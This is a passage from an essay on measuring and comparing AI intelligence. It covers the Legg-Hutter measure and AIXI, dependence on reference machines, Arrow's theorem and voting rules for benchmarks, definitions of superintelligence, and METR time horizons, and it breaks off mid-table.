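The total reward in any environment is at most 1, so V_μ^π, the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, lies between 0 and 1. For example, an agent might have to guess the number of heads in a toss of two coins each round, with a reward of 1/2 for a correct guess in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on. If the coins are fair, an agent that always guesses one head is right half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. Because the rewards define the goal, the agent needs no instructions, and the formula applies to dogs, flies and chess computers.

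K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it on a particular universal computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long counts 1,024 times as much as one whose shortest program is 20 bits long. There are infinitely many computable environments, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the total weight infinite.

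Legg and Hutter justify these weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. People continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth. 10 is considered the intelligent answer on IQ tests. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection has some force, because an agent may be wise to expect simple patterns, but we would need a further argument to conclude that success in a simple environment counts for more than success in a complicated one.

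The formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. So does Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because chess is one fairly complicated environment among many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A basic learner that records which action brought the most reward after each observation scores higher than both. A learner that also remembers its previous action does better still in an environment that rewards only alternating between two actions.

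Legg and Hutter admit that it is usually hard to work out which of two more complex agents scores higher. They suggest that humans may not score much above some machine-learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. The score ignores how much computation an agent uses, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes, so an agent that needs a century of computing for each move can tie with one that needs a second.

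### How AIXI chooses its actions

Hutter had already described the agent that gets the highest score, AIXI. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes its choice of action at step k in one line:

a_k = arg max_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} (r_k + … + r_m) · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

The letters a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, and m is the last step of AIXI's life. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

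1. AIXI considers every program q that would have produced its experience so far, and gives each the weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length.
2. For every possible sequence of future actions, it works out what rewards these programs would produce.
3. It averages over what the environment might do and assumes that it will pick the best action at each later step.
4. It takes the action with the highest average total and repeats the process after the next observation.

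No computer can do this exactly.

AIXI's top score follows almost directly from its definition. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) shows that, for many measures of this kind, an agent's score equals its expected reward in a single mixed environment. Being in this mixed environment is equivalent to being placed in one environment drawn at random, with probability equal to its weight, without knowing which one was drawn. AIXI is defined as the agent with the highest expected reward in this mixed environment.

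The agent with the highest average success isn't the best in every environment, as Genewein and colleagues stress. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a man offers a player twenty $10 notes, one at a time, and hands over each note if the player says yes. But if the player says yes to the thirteenth, the man shoots the player. An intelligent player learns to say yes and dies, while a less intelligent player who doesn't notice the pattern might say no to that note and survive.

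### How the weights change the winner

Suppose there are only three environments, and agents A and B can expect these rewards:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| First weighting | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Second weighting | 3/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |

Under the first weighting, A scores 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525 and B scores 0.25 + 0.225 + 0.1125 = 0.5875, so B is more intelligent. Under the second, A scores 0.7125 and B about 0.544, so A is more intelligent, although neither agent has changed. A scores higher whenever the first environment has more than 1.75 times the weight of the other two combined.

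Different reference machines can produce different weightings, because a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. Any universal machine can imitate any other with a fixed translation program, so changing machines lengthens the shortest programs by at most the translator's length. Legg and Hutter thought the choice of machine hardly mattered because they expected translators between reasonable machines to be short, but an extra 20 bits can divide an environment's weight by about a million.

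The choice of machine matters less for prediction in the long run. Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that uses similar weights, makes only a limited number of extra errors if it starts with a different machine, because it sees the right answer after each prediction. But *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls the choice of machine a widely recognised challenge, and notes that the probabilities two machines give to the same sequence can differ by any ratio. The problem is worse for an agent, because it sees only the results of the actions it takes.

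### Dogmatic weightings

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use this weakness to show how badly AIXI can behave. They start with any policy that a program can carry out, such as doing nothing, and build an environment that behaves exactly like the original mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows that policy. After the first departure, the environment gives zero reward forever.

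They then give the punishing environment almost all the weight and divide the rest among all computable environments in the original proportions. This weighting, which they call dogmatic, is legitimate because every environment still has some weight.

Suppose the dogmatic weighting gives the punishing environment 99% of the weight. Under the original weighting, AIXI could expect a reward of 0.02 for doing nothing and 0.9 for acting. Under the dogmatic weighting, doing nothing is still worth 0.02, but acting is worth only about 1% of 0.9, or 0.009, so AIXI does nothing. Experience never corrects this, because while AIXI does nothing, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations and their relative weights stay the same. AIXI would act only if the expected reward for doing nothing fell to about 0.01 or less.

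Several results about the score follow:

- If AIXI uses a weighting that is dogmatic about a very bad policy, it can score as close as one likes to the minimum on the original measure.
- If AIXI keeps its original weighting, a different measure can make it fail. Suppose 99% of the weight goes to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.
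- Any computable policy can score almost as high as the best agent. Under a weighting that is dogmatic about doing nothing, the best agent does nothing for as long as the rewards matter much, so a program that always does nothing nearly ties with it.
- If AIXI cares only about a fixed number of steps, some weighting gives every policy the same score. Each program on the corresponding machine begins with bits that scramble the agent's actions, and all scramblings count equally, so the actions make no difference on average.

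Under the second result's weighting, no agent with a fixed first action scores between 0.01 and 0.99. This also affects the idea of a continuum of intelligence, which Genewein and colleagues take from this score.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Policies can also be compared without weighting the environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, but Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is, so this property does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

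No policy dominates another across all computable environments, even if one is brilliant and the other always does nothing. If the brilliant policy ever does better, there must be some history after which it acts and the other doesn't. One can then construct a computable environment that repeats the observations and rewards of that history, and afterwards gives a reward of 1 forever for doing nothing and 0 forever for anything else. The do-nothing policy does better in this environment. The same construction works for any two policies.

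Unlike in the no-free-lunch theorems, agents' averages can differ here, but if two agents act differently while rewards still matter, either can come out ahead depending on how the environments are weighted. The proof doesn't need complicated environments, so limiting the measure to fairly simple ones doesn't avoid the result. One agent can dominate another only over a range of environments that excludes those constructed to favor the other.

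### Natural reference machines

One objection is that nobody would choose a dogmatic machine. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, and their proofs concern the worst choices, so scores based on ordinary machines might still rank very different agents the same way, such as a random agent and a good learner. But "natural" is hard to define. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to give each machine a probability based on how easily other machines can emulate it, but proved that no stable set of probabilities exists.

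One could instead require a short translator to and from some standard machine. This limits how far the weights can differ, but somebody still has to choose the standard, and even short translators allow a lot of bias. By Leike and Hutter's formula, a machine that makes AIXI stick to any policy worth more than 0.01 can imitate the original machine with only 7 extra bits. The translator in the other direction can also be fairly short if the policy is as simple as doing nothing.

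*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) proposes the further requirement that an agent should get the opposite score from a twin that treats every reward as a punishment and every punishment as a reward. A suitable machine achieves this, for example by giving each environment the same weight as its copy with the rewards reversed. An environment that permanently punishes disobedience then has the same weight as one that permanently rewards it. This removes one kind of bias, but it doesn't determine how much weight each pair of environments should get relative to other pairs.

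Averaging over all universal machines doesn't remove the choice either, because the weights in the average must still be chosen. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proves that mixing the predictors of all universal machines, with any positive weights, yields the same class of predictors as choosing one machine.

People could agree on a reference machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests a "Schelling point", an option that people settle on because they expect others to do so, and argues that the exact choice would then matter little for its results on prediction. The choice matters more for measuring intelligence, because switching reference machines can change which of two agents is more intelligent, whereas switching from metres to feet never changes which of two rods is longer.

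### Exploration and narrower sets of environments

AIXI has trouble with dogmatic weightings because it explores too little, so one remedy is to make it explore more. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) describes an agent like AIXI with an added exploration rule. The agent's average performance approaches the best possible in every deterministic computable environment.

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) have since proved a related result for an agent that doesn't model its environment. The agent predicts the total reward that will follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small fixed probability it acts at random. With suitable settings, it eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best performance still possible. The proof assumes that the agent's predictor gives some weight to the true pattern of rewards that the agent's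 behaviour produces. No deterministic agent, including AIXI, can match this result for margins below 1/4.

Optimality in this sense only requires an agent to eventually do as well as is still possible. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) points out that an agent that kills itself at the first step, and gets zero reward whatever happens next, therefore counts as optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) argues that agents that explore enough to be optimal in this sense end up destroyed or incapacitated, whereas AIXI may decide that more exploration isn't worth the risk. Long-run optimality also can't replace the Legg-Hutter score as a scale, because an agent either has it or lacks it. No computable agent has it over all computable environments, so it would put a crow and a language model in the same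 category.

Narrowing the set of environments works better in some cases. Leike and Hutter mention environments in which the agent can see everything relevant about its current state and can always return to any earlier state. An agent like AIXI that plans far enough ahead eventually performs optimally in these environments, whatever its starting weights. A video game that restarts after every loss may be such an environment, but driving a car is not.

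Genewein and colleagues consider limiting the score to tasks of current and future human interest. They concede that a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and that their own use of the score is "not literal". *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) goes further by replacing the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. This makes the score computable, but somebody has to choose the tasks and weights, as with a capability index.

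Bennett (2023) goes further in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, arguing that no claim about the intelligence of software alone can be objective, because software does nothing without something to interpret it. Bennett proposes that a learner should choose the policy that fits its examples while ruling out as little as possible, and proves that this is the best choice if all tasks are equally likely. But treating all tasks as equally likely is also a way of weighting them, and the set of tasks depends on the vocabulary chosen to describe the world, which brings back much of the original problem.

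Other recent work extends AIXI without removing its dependence on the weights. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lets AIXI pursue goals other than reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a theory of agents that learn about one another, and repeats the warning that a bad weighting can stop AIXI from ever acting optimally.

### Language models as reference machines

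Researchers can estimate the Legg-Hutter score by sampling. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) generates random bits until they form a complete program for an environment, tests the agent in it, and averages the rewards over many such programs. Short programs turn up more often, which gives them the greater weight the score requires. The estimate still depends on the machine that runs the programs.

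In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) tries to make that choice less arbitrary by using language models as reference machines, so that ideas common in human culture count as simple. The test asks AI models to continue sequences such as H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O, F (the first letters of the chemical elements in order), but it doesn't calculate the Legg-Hutter score. Because the test starts with a rule and generates the sequence from it, a weak model can help set questions that much stronger models can't answer.

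A question's difficulty is the lowest score of any hint that lets the reference model continue the sequence. A hint's score is its length in bits, which is smaller if the reference model assigns the wording a high probability, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the model processes. Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve models. With Qwen3-14B, a small model, as the reference, 51 questions passed every check, and success fell as difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. A model's ability is the difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. For the ten models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, ability and index score had a correlation of 0.76.

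Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with other reference machines, including a version of Microsoft's Phi-4. The published curves imply roughly these abilities, in bits:

| | Qwen3-14B as reference | Phi-4 as reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 | 152 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 | 98 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 scores higher than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with one reference machine and lower with the other. GPT-5.6 Sol has just over twice the ability of Flash-Lite in the first column but only about one and a half times in the second, although Hernández-Orallo presents the bits as a ratio scale. Some of this disagreement may be due to chance, because Phi-4 certified only 38 questions and the two sets of questions differed.

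## Turning many abilities into one ranking

In Hernández-Orallo's test, two language models swapped places when the reference machine changed. Even if testers agreed on a list of abilities and measured each one perfectly in every system, they would still need a rule for turning those measurements into a ranking.

### Dominance

The least controversial rule is dominance, which ranks one system above another only if it is at least as good at every ability and better at one or more. This rule doesn't require anyone to decide how much each ability matters. But it leaves two systems unranked if each is better at something, which is true of most pairs when the list of abilities is long.

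Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021), in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?*, calculate how often dominance ranks two randomly drawn systems, assuming independent abilities and no ties. The first system is better at any one ability with probability 1/2, so it is better at all n with probability 1/2^n. The second has the same chance, so dominance ranks the pair with probability 2 × 1/2^n, or 2^(1−n).

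Positive correlations between abilities make it more likely that one system scores higher than the other on all n of them. If scores follow normal curves and every two abilities have a correlation of 0.5, about the level in human mental tests, the probability is 2/(n + 1). This is because the n differences between the systems then behave like the differences between n random numbers and one extra random number, which all have the same sign only if the extra number is the lowest or highest of the n + 1.

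| Number of abilities | Pairs ranked, independent abilities | Pairs ranked, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 10% |

So even with a positive manifold, dominance on ten tests would leave about four pairs of people in five unranked.

With many independent abilities, almost no system dominates another. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (Ilienko and Jin, 2026) proves that this change comes at about 2·log₂(N) abilities for N random systems, or about 20 abilities for 1,000 systems. With 20 abilities, dominance ranks on average only about one of the 499,500 pairs of systems.

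Dominance is more useful when one system is far ahead in general. Suppose a new model's lead over an old one varies independently across abilities, with an average three times its standard deviation. The new model then has about a 99% chance of being ahead on all ten abilities. But one extra task at which the old model is better would leave the two unranked, and testers can always add tasks. Leike and Hutter showed that no policy dominates another over all computable environments.

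### Tasks as voters

Voting can rank pairs that dominance leaves open. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents by how well they do on it. This needs no common scale, so nobody has to convert chess wins into seconds saved in a maze. The simplest rule is to prefer whichever of two agents does better on more tasks. But suppose three agents perform as follows:

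| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | A | B | C |
| Task 2 | B | C | A |
| Task 3 | C | A | B |

A beats B on tasks 1 and 3, B beats C on tasks 1 and 2, and C beats A on tasks 2 and 3. Each agent loses to another on two of the three tasks, so majority comparisons don't identify a best agent. In a knockout contest, the agent that joins last always wins. For example, C wins if A and B meet first, and A wins if B and C meet first. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in 1785.

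Cycles also occur in real test results. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compared older language models on a test of formal logic. GPT-4 was the most accurate, followed by Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Qwen1.5 was the fastest, followed by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 gave the shortest output, followed by GPT-4 and Qwen1.5. GPT-4 therefore beat Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. The researchers found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of the MMLU benchmark, but they searched many combinations of models and measures to find them, and speed and brevity are not what most people mean by intelligence.

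### Arrow's theorem

As a graduate student, the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble isn't specific to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions for a voting rule. With systems as candidates and tasks as voters, they are:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
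- Weak Pareto: if A does better than B on every task, A ranks above B overall.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single task whose order always prevails.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of A and B depends only on how each task orders those two.

If there are at least three systems and a finite number of tasks, no rule meets all five conditions.

Majority voting violates the second condition. The Borda count, which gives a system more points the higher it ranks on each task, never produces a cycle but violates the fifth. In one example, Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on a history test by their average place on accuracy, speed and brevity. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all the others, faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Claude 3 Opus fell from third to fifth, behind GPT-3.5, although neither model's results had changed.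 Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

The philosopher Susan Hurley objected to applying the theorem to moral values because, although a voter might have had different preferences, a criterion can rank given alternatives in only one way. Her objection also applies to tasks. If three chess programs have already played, the rule for ranking them doesn't need to handle results that never happened. This is a good objection if the systems are fixed, but people who design a benchmark choose their rule before they know how future models will perform, so they have some reason to want one that works whatever the results.

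They may not need it to work for every possible result, however. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting with an odd number of voters never produces a cycle if preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the candidates can be placed along a line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes candidates less the further they are from it on either side. Of any three candidates on such a line, no voter ranks the middle one last. In the cycle above, each agent comes last on one task, so no such line exists.

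Gordienko and colleagues checked how often majorities give a consistent ranking across many sets of models and measures. Majorities always gave one with three measures of accuracy, and did so in 81% of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. The accuracy measures differ only in details such as how much extra text an answer may contain, so the perfect consistency there is good evidence that cycles are avoidable when the measures nearly agree, but much weaker evidence about abilities as different as remembering places and proving theorems.

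### Alexander's election among environments

Arrow's theorem assumes a finite number of voters, but there are infinitely many environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) uses this to compare agents without a numerical score. Each environment counts as a vote for the agent that earns more reward in it. The remaining problem is deciding which sets of environments are enough to win.

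Alexander decides this with an ultrafilter, a collection of winning sets that obeys four rules:

1. The empty set doesn't win.
2. A winning set still wins if one adds more environments to it.
3. The environments that two winning sets have in common also form a winning set.
4. For any set of environments, either that set wins or the remaining environments do.

A is more intelligent than B if the environments in which A earns more reward form a winning set. The third rule prevents cycles. If A beats B throughout one winning set and B beats C throughout another, then A beats C in every environment that belongs to both sets, and by the third rule those environments also form a winning set.

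Majority voting among three tasks breaks the third rule. Tasks 1 and 2 would win, and so would tasks 1 and 3, so task 1 would have to win by itself, but one task is not a majority. With any finite number of environments, an ultrafilter lets one environment decide the ranking by itself, which makes it a dictator in Arrow's sense. A single environment would be a poor test of intelligence, because for any agent, Alexander constructs another that ignores its observations and repeats the first agent's actions in that environment. The two earn the same reward there, so they would count as equally intelligent.

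With infinitely many environments, there are free ultrafilters, in which no environment wins by itself. Each gives a ranking of all agents, possibly with ties, that has no dictator and meets Arrow's other requirements for comparing two agents. But nobody can exhibit a free ultrafilter, and the proofs show only that they exist, not how to construct one. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* notes that results of this kind have led mathematical economists to grapple with the axiom of choice, which allows infinitely many selections without a rule for making them.

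Suppose A does better in every even-numbered environment and B in every odd-numbered one. Some free ultrafilters make A more intelligent and others make B more intelligent. Testing can't settle the comparison, because the results in any finite set of environments don't affect the ranking. A could beat B in the first billion environments and still be less intelligent. Alexander wants to prove theorems about intelligence, and he calls Elo ratings "infinitely more practical". His construction shows that a consistent ranking without a dictator is logically possible, but it gives no reason to think that any such ranking is the correct one.

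The comparison also ignores margins, so earning 10,000 more reward in an environment counts the same as earning 0.00001 more. Alexander defends this by pointing out that multiplying all the rewards in an environment by 10,000 gives an equivalent environment. Anyone who wants margins to count has to say which version of the environment has the right units.

### Comparable scores and the choice of weights

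Adding up scores removes the cycle. In this invented example, the three agents rank on each task as they did before:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Total | Total if task 1 counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 75 | 175 | 265 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 20 | 150 | 210 |
| C | 50 | 65 | 80 | 195 | 245 |

C comes first if the tasks count equally, and A comes first if task 1 counts double. B comes first if task 1 counts five times as much as task 3 and task 2 counts 20 times as much.

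The economist Amartya Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility remains even with numerical scores, unless the scores of different voters are comparable. Here, somebody must decide that 10 points on task 1 are worth as much as 10 points on task 3. Marking task 1 out of 200 instead of 100 would double its weight in the totals, so choosing a common scale also means choosing weights.

A less demanding alternative is to grade each system on every task as poor, acceptable, good or excellent, then rank systems by their median grade. This method meets Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades, and it doesn't require equal steps between grades. But the grades must mean the same thing on every task. If "good" means beating a beginner at chess but matching a professional at translation, the median grade doesn't mean much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that an impossibility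 result closely related to Arrow's holds if the thresholds for awarding grades may differ widely.

If one system is at least as good as another at every ability and better at one or more, any weighted average with positive weights ranks it higher. But if each system is better than the other at some abilities, the person who chooses the weights decides which ranks higher. The designers of a capability index partly make this choice when they select benchmarks.

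### Leaderboards under different rules

Whether AI systems ranked above people on a well-known benchmark has depended on the choice of rule. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) applied several voting rules to GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks with human results. On GLUE, humans came 15th by average score but second by the number of tasks on which they did best. On the harder SuperGLUE, an AI system had the best average, but humans came first under three of the voting rules.

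When all the measures in SuperGLUE had equal weight, no competitor beat all the others in majority comparisons. Google's T5 model did so when two of the measures each got half the weight and the rest got none. Rofin and colleagues found that 10 of the 22 competitors could win under some choice of weights and the other 12 could not.

The top of a ranking can be much more stable than the middle. Lanctot and colleagues compared eight game-playing programs on 54 Atari games, and the programs finished in a different order in every game. Nine voting rules for combining the results all ranked Rainbow first, but A3C ranked anywhere from second to fifth because it came first in many games and did less well in others. *DashArena* (2026), a benchmark for building interactive data dashboards, ranked eight models in the same order under three different rules. All three rules used the same head-to-head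 comparisons on one kind of work, so their agreement doesn't show that a ranking across very different abilities would be as stable.

A practical reason to prefer one rule to another is that it is harder to cheat. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of a benchmark's 24 tasks a developer would have to train a model on to bring it to the top of a list of 4,507 models. They assumed that such training puts the model first on each chosen task. The median model needed training on 13 tasks if the leaderboard used average scores, 12 if it used majority comparisons, and 22 if it used the average share of rivals that a model beats. The last rule, which gives the same order as the Borda count when there are no ties, was therefore the hardest of the three to rig. However, under this rule, adding a weak model can reverse the order of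 two stronger ones.

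## What "smarter than humans" and "how much smarter" can mean

Any ranking of machines and humans depends on which tasks count and how much weight each gets. A machine could still be simply smarter than people if its lead were so large that these choices made little difference to the ranking. How much smarter it would be is a separate question, and it may have no answer, because a scale can rank things without measuring the differences between them. The Mohs scale, for example, ranks diamond as harder than corundum but does not show how much harder.

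### The human standard

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject a linear model of progress in which AI starts out narrow, reaches human-level general intelligence and then becomes superintelligent. In that model, a chess program that plays better than humans still ranks below them because it can do little else.

They object that the human level is a poor marker on such a line. It shifts, since mastery of chess once seemed a pinnacle of human intellect but stopped counting as one after machines achieved it. It is also vague, because equally plausible ways of weighting tasks might give the same system very different scores. And it favours whatever humans are good at. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, but nobody uses them as the standard. Humans learn languages easily but reason badly about abstract propositions, and almost all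 human plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space.

The point about chess is weak. People changed their minds because they found that a machine can play chess well and do nothing else, which taught them something about chess but didn't change human abilities. A general theory of intelligence shouldn't put humans at the centre, but the question of whether machines surpass humans has to refer to them. Vagueness is a problem, but mainly for mixed cases, just as a truckload of sand is clearly a heap even though nobody can say exactly how many grains make one.

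Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect most cases to be mixed. They call AI a strange intelligence, one that combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unfamiliar from people, sometimes within a single domain. An image classifier can recognise objects under a huge range of conditions and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Experiments with subtly altered images suggest that classifiers respond consistently to features people can't see, and people have blind spots of their own, such as optical illusions. Errors like the strawberry one therefore don't prove that a system understands nothing, although critics often say they do. Neither one absurd mistake nor a high score on an IQ test is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

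The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term "savant systems" for AI that surpasses humans in some fields but falls short in others. She warns that superintelligence may arrive without the warning some people expect, an earlier AI that behaves like a normal human. An improving system would have to pass through the human level if intelligence were a single quantity. If intelligence has many dimensions, a system can overtake humans in one field after another without ever being their equal overall.

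Chilson and Schwitzgebel think humans will probably keep some advantages for as long as human and machine architectures differ. This forecast may be right, but it is coherent only if the opposite forecast, that a machine will beat humans at nearly everything, is coherent too.

### Superintelligence without a single scale

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". Like Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, this one compares performance domain by domain and needs no total score. It is less strict than dominance because "virtually all" allows exceptions, so one obscure task at which people still do better would not refute a claim of superintelligence.

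A rule that allows exceptions can't rank all minds, however. Suppose 20 systems take 20 tests. On the first test they finish in the order 1 to 20. On the second, system 1 drops from first place to last, on the third, system 2 does the same, and so on. Each system then beats the next one on 19 tests out of 20, but system 20 also beats system 1 on 19, so the ranking is circular. Bostrom's definition avoids this problem because it compares every system only with humans. To apply it, someone still has to list the domains of interest and say what "greatly" means in each.

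The philosopher Tim Crane denies that there is such a thing as superintelligence. In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, he argues that intelligence is an evaluative concept, like morality or rationality. People judge whether thinking is intelligent by standards that depend on the context. Someone who reasons poorly in mathematics may have sharp insight into other people, which is also intelligence. Crane concludes that intelligence has no hidden nature for scientists to discover, and that there is no scale of intelligence running from bacteria up to philosophers.

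Crane's rejection of superintelligence doesn't follow from this. People also judge cooking by many standards, and one cook can still be better than another by nearly all of them. Crane accepts that there are facts about human cognitive capacities, and Bostrom's definition relies only on those facts.

Critics also accuse Bostrom of using "intelligence" in three senses. In his definition, it means the ability to do the cognitive tasks that humans do. When he discusses how fast a machine could improve, it means a single quantity whose growth he models with an equation. When he argues that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, such as making paperclips, it means skill at prediction and planning. The case for an intelligence explosion moves from the first sense to the second. A machine that beats humans at every cognitive task would be better at building AI, but if its intelligence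 is a mixture of separate abilities, no single variable grows at a rate proportional to its own size.

This is a fair objection to the equation, though not to the definition. Several abilities could improve at once, but rapid growth in all of them would be less likely if each needed its own kind of improvement.

David Chalmers, another philosopher, had offered a way around the problem in a 2010 paper on the singularity. His argument needs two capacities, G and H, and neither has to be intelligence. An increase in G must bring at least a proportional increase in the ability to create systems with G, and H must tend to rise with G. For example, G could be skill at AI research and H skill at designing medicines. If each system can build a successor with more G, both capacities grow. The argument doesn't require all minds to fit on one scale, but it does require a meaningful way to measure G,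 since it compares proportional increases. H might also stop rising with G if machines kept getting better at AI research but not at designing medicines.

### Pinker and Aaronson on coherence

The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further than the critics of Bostrom's equation and doubts that superintelligence is coherent. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson 2022), an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, he defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. A basketball strategy, for example, is intelligent if the team wants to win but stupid if it wants to lose. Pinker inferred that "there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments". Legg and Hutter start from a very similar definition but reach a single number by averaging over environments, so the definition alone doesn't rule out a single measure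 of intelligence.

Aaronson admitted that he had no principled definition of superintelligence and gave an example instead. He imagined an AI that simulates Albert Einstein's brain at a thousand times its original speed. Given the physics known in 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. If thousands of such copies worked alongside equally fast versions of John von Neumann and Jane Austen, humans would have little intellectual work left except to understand the results and put them into practice.

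Pinker replied that brilliance is not an all-purpose power, since Einstein was wrong about quantum physics and offered impractical advice on world government. He added that speed helps little when the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity. If each extra bit of length doubles the number of theories, a machine that checks them a thousand times faster can search theories only about 10 bits longer in the same time. Aaronson answered that the simulated Einstein would have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts and could use it a thousand times faster. Pinker's stronger objection is that work with telescopes, particle accelerators and clinical trials would still take time, so thinking a thousand times faster wouldn't make science a thousand times faster.

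In the second round, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers. He argued that anyone could list and recognise them, but that they correspond to no single thing in the world and nobody could gain them by scaling up steroids. He also noted that if superintelligence meant very high scores on IQ tests, it had existed since the 1970s, when simple programs could recall strings of digits far better than people.

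Aaronson distinguishes incoherent ideas, such as a square circle, from coherent but physically impossible ones, such as a perpetual motion machine. Pinker's comparison of superintelligence with Superman treats it as coherent, which leaves only the question of whether anyone could build it. Aaronson sees no physical obstacle, since childbirth and energy, rather than what is physically possible, limited the size of the human brain. He also imagines a 19th-century sceptic who finds it absurd that one device could play music, send letters and manage accounts. Computers do all of these by running programs, so abilities that look unrelated can have a common mechanism. Pinker is right, though, that a list of abilities doesn't prove that they share a mechanism.

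The sped-up Einstein thinks the same thoughts as the original a thousand times faster, so he is smarter by a definite amount in that one respect. We have no such ratio for two different minds. Aaronson also suggests a being as far above von Neumann in understanding as von Neumann was above an average person. That comparison requires a scale of understanding on which the sizes of the two gaps can be compared.

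### Hours of human work

Working time is a promising unit because it has a true zero and meaningful ratios. METR uses it to measure an AI model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes in 50% of attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analyses a version in which software engineers attempted most of the 228 tasks and METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks, METR used an expert's figure instead.

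In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can take over 27-hour jobs, because it would fail half of them. METR's original method fits a curve to each model's results:

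log-odds of success = α − β · log₂(task length)

The model's horizon depends on both α and β. Each doubling of a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by β, so a model with a small β succeeds at some very long tasks but also fails some short ones. In an invented example, system A has a β of 0.6 and system B has a β of 1.2.

| Required success rate | Horizon of A | Horizon of B |
|---|---|---|
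| 50% | 10 hours | 5 hours |
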